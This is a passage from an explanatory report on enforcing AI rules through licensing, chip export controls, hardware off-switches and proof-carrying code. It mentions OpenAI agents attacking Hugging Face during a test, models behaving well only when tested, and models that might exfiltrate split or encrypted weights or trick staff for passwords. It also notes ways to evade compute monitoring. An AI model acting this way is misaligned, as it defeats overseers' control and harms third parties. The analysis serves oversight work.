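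Licensing could also give government too much power. An official who can refuse permits can use that power to punish critics or reward friends, and some people suspected that the June order against Anthropic was an example. Published standards and a right to appeal reduce this risk, but they also slow the regulator down.

### Judging what nobody can measure

A regulator cannot simply measure whether a model is safe. If 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. Only about 16% of the flagged models would be dangerous, and two dangerous models would pass.

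The burden of proof determines what happens to the 116 flagged models. If the government must justify each order, officials may have too little evidence against most of the 18 dangerous models and let them proceed. If developers must earn a permit, all 116 have to wait, including the 98 safe ones. The choice depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay. The case for making developers prove safety is strong even with a poor test when the risk is human extinction, but not when there is only a modest risk of financial loss.

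Neither approach catches the two dangerous models that passed. More dangerous models would pass if they recognised tests and behaved well during them, and an approval might then give the public false confidence.

A licence can, however, require precautions that inspectors know how to check, without certifying that a model is safe. These could include strong protection for the weights, a test environment without internet access, and staff who can stop an experiment at any hour. The July attack shows the value of this approach, because OpenAI needed a better barrier around the test, rather than a complete theory of AI safety, to keep its agents from reaching Hugging Face.

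Such a licence would make accidents less likely, but it would not provide the proof Russell wants that a model could never escape. Companies could also satisfy inspectors and still miss an unfamiliar danger. However, regulators could start using such a licence now.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The new majority can decide which bills get hearings and votes, and its committees can demand documents and testimony from companies. The majority can also refuse to pass a federal law that overrides state rules.

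According to Wilkins, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development to top the agenda "on day one". But it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats would support the Sanders and Casar bill.

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and President Trump, who opposes tighter AI regulation, can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, it would therefore need substantial Republican support to become law.

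Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, to which legislators have already tried to add controls on chips. He could veto that too, though doing so would be more politically damaging. The two bipartisan House bills are more likely to become law than a ban or a general licensing system. But their effect would depend on the administration, because both let a cabinet member decide whether to issue an order.

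## Controls built into AI chips and their sale

Controls on AI chips could work even on a company that disobeys a permit requirement or a shutdown order, because it can't train a frontier model without tens of thousands of chips. The United States already limits which AI chips China can buy, and Congress is close to passing tighter limits. Researchers have also designed chips that would stop working unless someone kept renewing their permission to run, but these designs are still mostly theoretical.

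### Where the supply narrows

Nvidia designs most of the world's high-end AI chips, and a few other companies, including Google, Amazon and AMD, design nearly all the rest outside China. Most of these companies rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that do this. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, for around $200 million or more each.

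A government can intervene at several points in this chain, but some interventions take effect much sooner than others. If ASML stops delivering machines to a country, that country's chip production suffers years later, whereas developers there notice within months if Nvidia stops delivering chips. Only a control inside the chip could halt a training run that is already under way.

AI chips are also easy to count, because a cluster of 100,000 current Nvidia chips costs several billion dollars and needs well over 100 megawatts of power.

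### Export controls and smuggling

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the best AI chips to China, though it has changed the cut-off several times. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, which Congress wants to keep out of China. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there, but it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

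Some chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators a year later that people are smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

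Smuggling on this scale could supply enough chips to train a frontier model. An H100, the predecessor of Nvidia's H200, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Working together, 140,000 of them could repeat the largest known training run (5 × 10²⁶ operations) in about 100 days. With only 10,000, the same run would take four years, but the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a month. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so these figures are an upper limit on what anyone has done with them.

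A Chinese company that can rent AI chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia has no need to smuggle them. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the Commerce Department has new rules on such remote access, which concern Malaysia and Singapore in particular. The rules face the same legal doubt as the June order against Anthropic, which also treated remote use as an export.

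All these rules are meant to keep China behind, and they don't limit what American developers may train. The controls could still help a safety law indirectly. The usual objection to slowing American developers is that China would catch up, and a longer lead leaves more room to slow down. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which the US government would not be able to control.

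### The chip measures in the defence bill

The final text of the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, contains three bills on chips, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
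| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days to bring their rules into line |

The text would also oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). This would give the department's new rules a much stronger legal basis.

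If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will grow about elevenfold in 18 months. A Chinese developer that couldn't get better chips during the ban would need about 11 times as many of its existing chips to keep up.

Chipmakers have long opposed such measures. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar bill from that year's defence package. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind both bills, said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against him. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were again lobbying to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The Chinese government also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

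Nvidia lost much of its influence in Congress because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought its chips. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped divert the chips to China. Lawmakers then learned that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

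ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, won a concession in the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned it from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would allow this with US permission.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance of passing as part of it. But the bill's passage isn't certain. The House passed its July version by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 9 December The Business Times expected Congress to pass the final text within days.

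### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the travel time of signals to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs it with a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply 2 milliseconds after sending a message, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

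A fast reply from a chip to a server is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its key. If the reply is slow, that is much weaker evidence that someone has moved the chip, because the network may be busy. The check also can't distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, a few kilometres across the water. If the owner disconnects the chip, the server receives no reply, so an inspector still has to visit.

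Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does something similar. It combines reply times with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. On 30 November, three days before Huang faced the senators, the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

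The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. The bill first introduced in the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them. A redraft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year and required only technology that was already feasible when the law took effect. Exporters might not have to use location checks. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location checks, expects these to be the main method but notes that periodic physical inspections would also count.

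The main limitation of location checks for preventing unsafe AI is that a chip can be where its owner said it would be and still be training something dangerous. A location check on OpenAI's chips would have found nothing wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### A chip that stops without a licence

In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that versions of this technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a way to make the licence check much harder to defeat.

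Petrie's chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. It would also keep an allowance that works like prepaid credit on a phone.

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
2. Each block generates a long random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that licenses the chip.
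3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the circuit it controls.

Suppose a block controls an adder that performs a billion operations a second, and each licence adds 86.4 trillion operations to its allowance, enough for a day at full speed. The chip powers on at midnight, and the first licence raises the allowance from zero to 86.4 trillion. By 6 a.m. the adder has used 21.6 trillion, leaving 64.8 trillion. If a second licence arrives then, the allowance rises to 151.2 trillion and the adder can run for another 42 hours. Without it, the adder stops after another 18 hours. If a thief unplugs the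 chip at 6 a.m., the remaining 64.8 trillion operations are lost, and the chip won't work again without a new licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If each of the 1,000 blocks on a million chips received two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 trillion licences. The blocks generate numbers from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the chance that a new number matched any earlier one would be about one in 10²⁶.

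Licences have to expire by themselves because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building at an unknown address. But the authority can't cancel a licence it has already granted. With daily licences, a dangerous training run could continue for up to a day after the authority decided to stop it. Hourly licences would cut the delay but would stop harmless work whenever the connection failed for an hour. Petrie leans towards licences lasting days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection.

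The authority also has to know that something is wrong. An authority would probably have kept renewing OpenAI's licences during the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had not noticed.

The lock's strength comes from the number of blocks. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 to a chip would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Unlocking 10,000 stolen chips would then require defeating most of their 100 million blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie aims for the lock to withstand a secret private project with a $1 billion budget and, more ambitiously, a state that has the chips in its own laboratories.

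The paper presents a design, not a working chip. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and Nvidia or another leading designer would have to cooperate. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work. An earlier proposal by Petrie would be quicker to introduce because it would use security hardware that chips already contain, but a skilled attacker might have to defeat only one component.

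### Enforcing a rule without seeing the work

An off-switch affects every program alike, so the authority has to find out separately what the chip's owner is doing. "Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would let the chip itself apply a rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British government's research agency ARIA, describes an extra processor beside the AI chip that produces verifiable statements about what the chip has done and will do. A secure enclosure protects the device, which disables itself if it detects tampering.

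Suppose several countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without approval. A company starts a run on 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The extra processors count the operations and exchange signed totals. After 58 days each chip has done about 2 × 10²¹ operations, the total reaches the limit, and the processors block further training of that model. An inspector receives a signed statement that the run stopped at the limit, without the training data, code or weights ever leaving the company.

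Counting the operations is difficult. The company could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save the model and resume under another name. To prevent this, the processors would have to attach the running total to the saved file and block any model that lacked one. They would also have to distinguish training a model from running it for users, which involves much of the same arithmetic.

A processor can enforce only rules that software can check, such as a limit on the number of operations, so it cannot enforce a ban on models that could escape human control.

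Rival countries would also have to trust the extra processor, and each might suspect the other of hiding a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides either design it jointly and explain every choice, or each supply a processor, with the device locking if the outputs differ. They think buyers could tolerate an increase in overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

Someone also has to check that factories follow the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices and examine some of those down to the circuits. If someone slips n altered devices into the supply, and the tests always detect alterations, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

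| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This protects a limit on giant training runs well, because breaking the limit would take thousands of altered chips. But it does little to prevent model theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

Some of the parts already exist, such as the open-source security projects OpenTitan and Caliptra. The enclosure looks like the hardest part, because engineers can check a processor's logic mathematically but have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

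### Who would hold the keys

A lock on every advanced chip would be an attractive target for hackers. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, made this argument against building kill switches into chips in August 2025. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to compulsory location checks. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The precedent is a weak argument against a location check that only times a signed reply, since the check reveals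 nothing about the user's data and can't turn anything off. It is a much stronger argument against an off-switch, where a mistake could halt data centres that hospitals and banks rely on.

Governments could also abuse the switch. The June order against Anthropic showed how abruptly the American government can act. If it alone controlled chip licences, it could shut down any foreign data centre that used American chips, including those of allies, by not renewing the licences for a few days. Few countries would knowingly buy such chips if they had an alternative, and China would have another reason to build its own.

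Petrie proposes dividing the power by requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. But for a given number of parties, making reckless approvals harder makes abusive shutdowns easier. If n parties hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, then k parties can approve a run by signing, and n − k + 1 can block one by refusing, so raising k lowers the number needed to block. With five parties and three required signatures, it takes three to approve a run and three to block one. If all five have to sign, a dangerous run needs everyone's approval, but any one party can stop everybody's chips.

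The keys also need protection. A thief with enough of them could license any chip, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests storing backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock every chip.

### Chips already sold and better algorithms

Chips already in use have no such off-switch, and nobody can add the thousands of circuits it needs to a finished chip. These chips would gradually matter less as new ones came into use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued once every new chip had an off-switch, the older chips would provide half of that total after 10 months and an eighth after two and a half years.

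However, the old chips' share would fall only because the total grew. Most of them would remain, and better training methods would make each one more useful. Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep a register of these chips, and they accept that small amounts of computing would always escape the system.

A group with 1,000 unlocked H100s can do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, or 1/145 of the largest known training run. If methods improve at the slowest rate Barnett cites (a factor of 3 a year), the group could match the model from that run in about four and a half years. At the fastest rate (a factor of 60 a year), it could do so in about 15 months.

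Regulators could lower the compute limit each year to compensate. After two years at the slow rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which still affects few developers. At the fast rate it would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²², which a single server with eight H100s can perform in about 100 days. A rule that strict would cover thousands of universities and small companies, and the main attraction of regulating through compute is that it affects few developers.

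Defenders of compute limits can reply that better methods also help the companies with the most chips. Those companies would reach each dangerous ability first, under supervision, and everyone else would have some warning. The warning could be very valuable for software security, since a company could use its model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It may help less against an engineered virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine might take longer than the warning lasts.

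### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also divide a training run among sites small enough to escape notice. In ordinary training, the chips have to be close together because they exchange updates after every step, and each step takes only seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their results.

Sites that train a model together can save a lot of time by exchanging results less often. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. Doing this after every 20-second training step would be impractically slow. If the sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, they train for nearly three hours between exchanges, and communication adds about 16% to the training time. Fifty sites with 2,000 chips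 each could then do the work of one very large data centre, although each would draw only a few megawatts, like many ordinary commercial data centres.

This makes satellite images and power monitoring less effective at finding a secret run, and it makes scattered smuggled chips more useful. It matters much less for an off-switch or an operation counter, which works wherever the chip is. To evade those, a developer would need chips made without them, which would be easy to get for the first few years.

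## Hardware that runs only software proved safe

Stuart Russell proposes dealing with people who ignore every rule by building computers that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. Such a computer would detect a violation before it did any harm, stop it without waiting for an official, and treat an outlaw the same as a law-abiding company. That would satisfy three of the four conditions for an enforceable rule. The fourth, that the rule be precise enough to apply, is harder to meet because a machine can check a proof only if someone has specified exactly what the proof must show.

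Computer scientists have built such checkers for small programs since the 1990s, and AI systems can now write very long proofs. But nobody has proved that a frontier model will stay within even one of Russell's red lines.

### From blocking bad programs to admitting good ones

An ordinary computer runs almost any program its owner opens, unless security software recognises the program as malicious. In his Senate testimony, Russell proposed switching to machines that run a program only if there is evidence that it is safe. The difference matters most for new programs. Ordinary computers will run a new virus until someone adds it to a list of known threats, whereas Russell's machines would never run it, because it would have no proof of safety.

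He suggested starting with signatures. An authorised producer signs each program with a secret key, and the machine checks the signature before running the program, as many web browsers already do. This needs no new science, but a signature shows only who made a program, so OpenAI could have signed the models that attacked Hugging Face. Somebody also has to decide which producers to authorise, and could show favouritism, as a licensing agency could.

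In the second stage, a proof of safety replaces the signature. The machine checks the proof itself and runs the program only if the proof is correct, no matter who wrote the program. Russell saw this as a way to avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

Russell told the senators that the switch would be "a huge lift". To speed it up, he suggested that software companies release new versions of their products that run only on checking machines. Customers would buy the machines to get the products, which would give other software companies a reason to do the same. But it would be hard to get a company to go first. If only 5% of its customers owned checking machines, it would give up 95% of its sales of the new version. A government could help by buying only checking machines for its own offices, or by requiring them.

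The incentive also works only on people who want the new products. Someone who wants to run a stolen model can keep using an old computer, which is also a weakness of off-switches.

### How a program can carry its proof

Russell has in mind proof-carrying code, a technique George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. They wanted an operating system to run untrusted programs at full speed without risking a crash. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a procedure with four steps.

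1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions for each, and what the program may take for granted when it starts.
2. A simple tool goes through the program's instructions and derives a logical statement called the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program can't break the policy.
3. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof along with the program.
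4. The receiver derives the statement again from the program it has received, and a small checker confirms that the proof really proves it. The program can then run as often as the receiver likes, with no further checks.

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but the producer does that, and the receiver only has to run a routine check. The receiver doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone alters the program on the way, the receiver derives a different statement to check the proof against, and the old proof will normally fail. It passes only if the altered program also obeys the policy.

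For example, this program adds up an array, a row of n numbers that the computer stores as a[0], a[1] and so on up to a[n − 1]:

    i = 0
    total = 0
    while i < n:
        total = total + a[i]
        i = i + 1

Suppose the policy lets the program read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n, since memory outside that range might hold someone else's password. The policy also guarantees that n is a non-negative whole number. The producer can't check every n individually, so it supplies an invariant, a fact that stays true however many times the loop repeats. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The proof needs only three short arguments.

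| What the proof must show | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | i is 0 and n is at least 0, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n |
| Every read is allowed | The loop continues only while i < n, so together with the invariant, 0 ≤ i < n |
| Each pass keeps the invariant true | i and n are whole numbers and i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n |

These arguments hold whether the array has five numbers or five billion. If the programmer had written "while i ≤ n", the second argument would fail. With five numbers, the program would read a[5], which is past the last number, a[4]. No valid proof would exist, so the receiver would refuse the program.

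The proof shows only that the program stays within the array's bounds. It doesn't show that the total is correct, or that nobody will use the program to aim a missile.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out particular messages from network traffic. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters made safe in other ways. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated a tool that turned Java programs into machine code and automatically attached a proof that the code obeyed Java's rules about data types.

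Larger programs were much harder to prove correct. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Proving that the code met its specification took a team of experts roughly 20 person-years.

### Extending the idea to AI and to physical machines

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies proof-carrying code to the control of advanced AI. It proposes AI chips that run only programs with proofs of safety, and similar checks in other dangerous equipment. A machine that makes DNA would start work only if given a proof that the order was safe, and a drone would need a proof before taking off. A terrorist trying to make and spread a virus would then have to get past a separate check at every stage.

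AI would do most of the work. It would discover useful methods, write programs that apply them and prove that the programs meet their specifications. People would keep control of the specifications and would not let AI write the program that checks the proofs. A dishonest AI could still submit a false proof, but the checker would reject it. The checker can be small enough for people to examine line by line. One checker for Metamath, a mathematical language, has only 300 lines.

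Under their plan, people would probably have to give up running most powerful neural networks, which is a large drawback and easy to miss. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A neural network would still do the learning, but AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary software that people could verify. They expect this software to perform as well as the network, since they think neural networks are especially good at learning, not at running what they have learned.

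Converting an AI into readable code is the most doubtful step in the plan. Researchers can identify some of the mechanisms inside a language model, but nobody has converted a whole frontier model into readable code that works as well. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI might need to reach human level before it could write out everything it knew, and by then it would already be dangerous. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI study the first one's network from the outside.

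Russell has suggested that a more modest kind of system, which he calls a formal oracle, might pass the check. It only chooses the next valid step in a proof or calculation, so it can state only what follows from the information people gave it. He thinks such a system would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still worth a great deal of money. It could help design a safer car, but it would not replace a chatbot or an agent that books flights.

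### Writing down what "safe" means

Unlike the array program, an AI model has no one-line definition of safety, so Russell relies on red lines instead. Some of those are also hard to write as formulas.

A ban on a system copying itself could say that the model must never send its weights over the network, but compliance would be hard to prove because the model could encrypt the weights or split them into thousands of innocent-looking messages. A stricter rule, which limits all outgoing data, is easier to prove. All the model's messages could pass through a short program that counts the data sent and stops at 10 gigabytes a day. That is enough for about three million pages of text, but sending a full copy of a one-terabyte model would take at least 100 days. The invariant is that the amount sent today never exceeds the limit, and proving it is about as easy as proving the array program safe.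 The proof works for any weights, so nobody has to understand the model.

The ban on breaking into other computers is harder, because an attack may need only a few kilobytes. The surrounding program could provably block all network access, but then the model couldn't search the web or send an email. If the model may contact some computers, the rule has to define breaking in. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an agent could meet that specification by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

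Russell's remaining example, advising terrorists on biological weapons, depends on what the model's words mean. A formula would have to separate dangerous advice from a biology lesson in every language and every code that two people might agree on, and no one knows how to write such a formula.

A proof can often limit what a model is connected to, but not yet what it outputs. Limiting connections would still help against a system trying to escape, but it would do little to stop people from making biological weapons with open-weight models, as Russell fears they will.

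### Proving something about a neural network

A second obstacle is that, even with a perfect definition of safety, the proof would have to cover a model's weights as well as its program. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies numbers by the weights and adds the results. A harmless model and a dangerous one can use exactly the same program with different weights, so a chip that required only a proof that the program never reads outside its memory would run both.

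The proof therefore has to cover the weights and what the model will do with every possible input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Nobody can try them all, so the proof needs a simple fact that holds for every prompt, like the invariant in the array program. Engineers design programs so that such facts hold, but training doesn't produce a model with any obvious ones.

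Some properties of small networks can be proved. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would never give a certain warning when the other aircraft was far away. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and about 13,000 weights, and took only five numbers as input. A model with a trillion weights is more than 70 million times larger, and its input can be a whole book.

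A rule meant to stop development must also cover training. The chip has to accept or reject the training program before the model exists, and a proof about that program establishes little about the weights it will produce. The chip could allow the training and then refuse to run the trained model without a separate proof. But training itself runs the model millions of times, and in reinforcement learning the model may already be acting as an agent. To be safe, the chip would have to require, from the start of training, proved limits on what the model can connect to.

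### Rice's theorem and what it rules out

Some researchers think mathematics rules out proving AI safe. They usually start from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have a particular property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

Whether a program is safe can depend on the answer to any puzzle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The search can be replaced with any other program, so that the safe opens only if that program finishes. A perfect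 safety checker could therefore predict whether any program would ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

But Russell's machine can wrongly refuse some safe programs, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. If nobody has a proof for the Goldbach program, the machine refuses it, which matters little because few people want to run it. The Linux operating system already applies this principle to small programs that users add to its core. It analyses each one and rejects any it can't show to be safe.

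Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could prove a program safe by checking every state the machine might reach. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is true in principle but doesn't help much in practice. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and a computer checking a billion billion of them a second would take about 40,000 years. A safe program may therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

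### What the 2026 papers prove

Pérez-Acle examines what a gatekeeper can learn about a program from machine-checkable evidence alone. For a ban such as "never open the safe", watching the program will eventually reveal any violation, but no set of checkable rules can clear every program that complies. Two other requirements are that a program never reveal a secret and that it always eventually answer. For each of these, no set of checkable rules can identify every program that complies, and none can identify every program that doesn't.

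He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker will fail to certify. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A checker that never makes a mistake can't accept any such proof, because the program would then find it and open the safe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

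If a program can run for only an hour, a gatekeeper can find out what it does by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, because someone can write a program that runs the faster checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

These results describe the worst case. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps missed none. Hard-to-check programs are common only among those written to defeat the checker. An AI might well write such programs, but a machine that required proofs would not run them.

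Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. He counts proof-carrying code among the methods that work this way. He leaves open whether any real use of AI has such a list, and suggests studying one application in detail. The 2026 paper *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain level of complexity, and therefore recommends moving towards proofs.

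*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no method of verifying systems that can carry out any computation can be always correct, cover every case and run in a reasonable time, all at once. The paper also finds that no general procedure can tell in advance whether an AI that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change, even if it is safe today. Adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't solve this, because a supervisor capable enough to do the job is just as hard to verify.

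He concludes that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing in any important way, can have a lasting certificate of safety. His theorems don't require a conclusion that strong, because they rule out a single procedure that works for all systems, and a developer needs a proof for only one system. He accepts that a single fixed system can be checked in principle, although the work may be impossibly long. His result about self-modification also assumes that the changes can break the safety property. The 10-gigabyte limit described earlier holds whatever the weights are, so a model that rewrote its own weights could not break it unless it could also rewrite the program that enforced the limit.

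Proof-carrying code can also handle self-modification by requiring a new proof after every change and keeping the system from running until it has one. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system would have to stop each time, and that it could not take a safe action whose proof was too complex. These are serious commercial drawbacks. A company whose model improves every hour would not want to wait a day for each proof, but a regulator worried about runaway self-improvement might welcome the delay.

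### What machine-checked mathematics changes

In 1996 Necula and Lee considered producing the proofs one of the most serious obstacles to using their method widely. That obstacle is now much smaller. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A version with 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own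 computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No person could have read the first version of the proof carefully, but a program simpler than the AI that found it could check it. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped for this division of labour. The second version was about 224 times shorter, so AI-written proofs may also become short enough to send with a program and check on arrival.

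The result changes which programs a checking machine could accept. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. A program could search for a number that violates the inequality and open a vault if it found one. Nobody could prove this program safe until November 2026. A machine like Russell's could now accept such a proof and run the program.

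But Alpöge and Claude only needed to find a proof, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis. There is no agreed, exact statement of what it means for an AI system to remain under human control. An AI could suggest one, but people would have to judge whether it meant what they wanted, because a proof checker will also accept a proof of the wrong statement.

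A statement also has to be true before anyone can prove it. The claim that a current model will never help a terrorist is very probably false, since people keep finding ways around models' safeguards. A better theorem prover can't make the claim true, but it might help engineers design a new kind of system by checking at each stage whether a proof was still possible.

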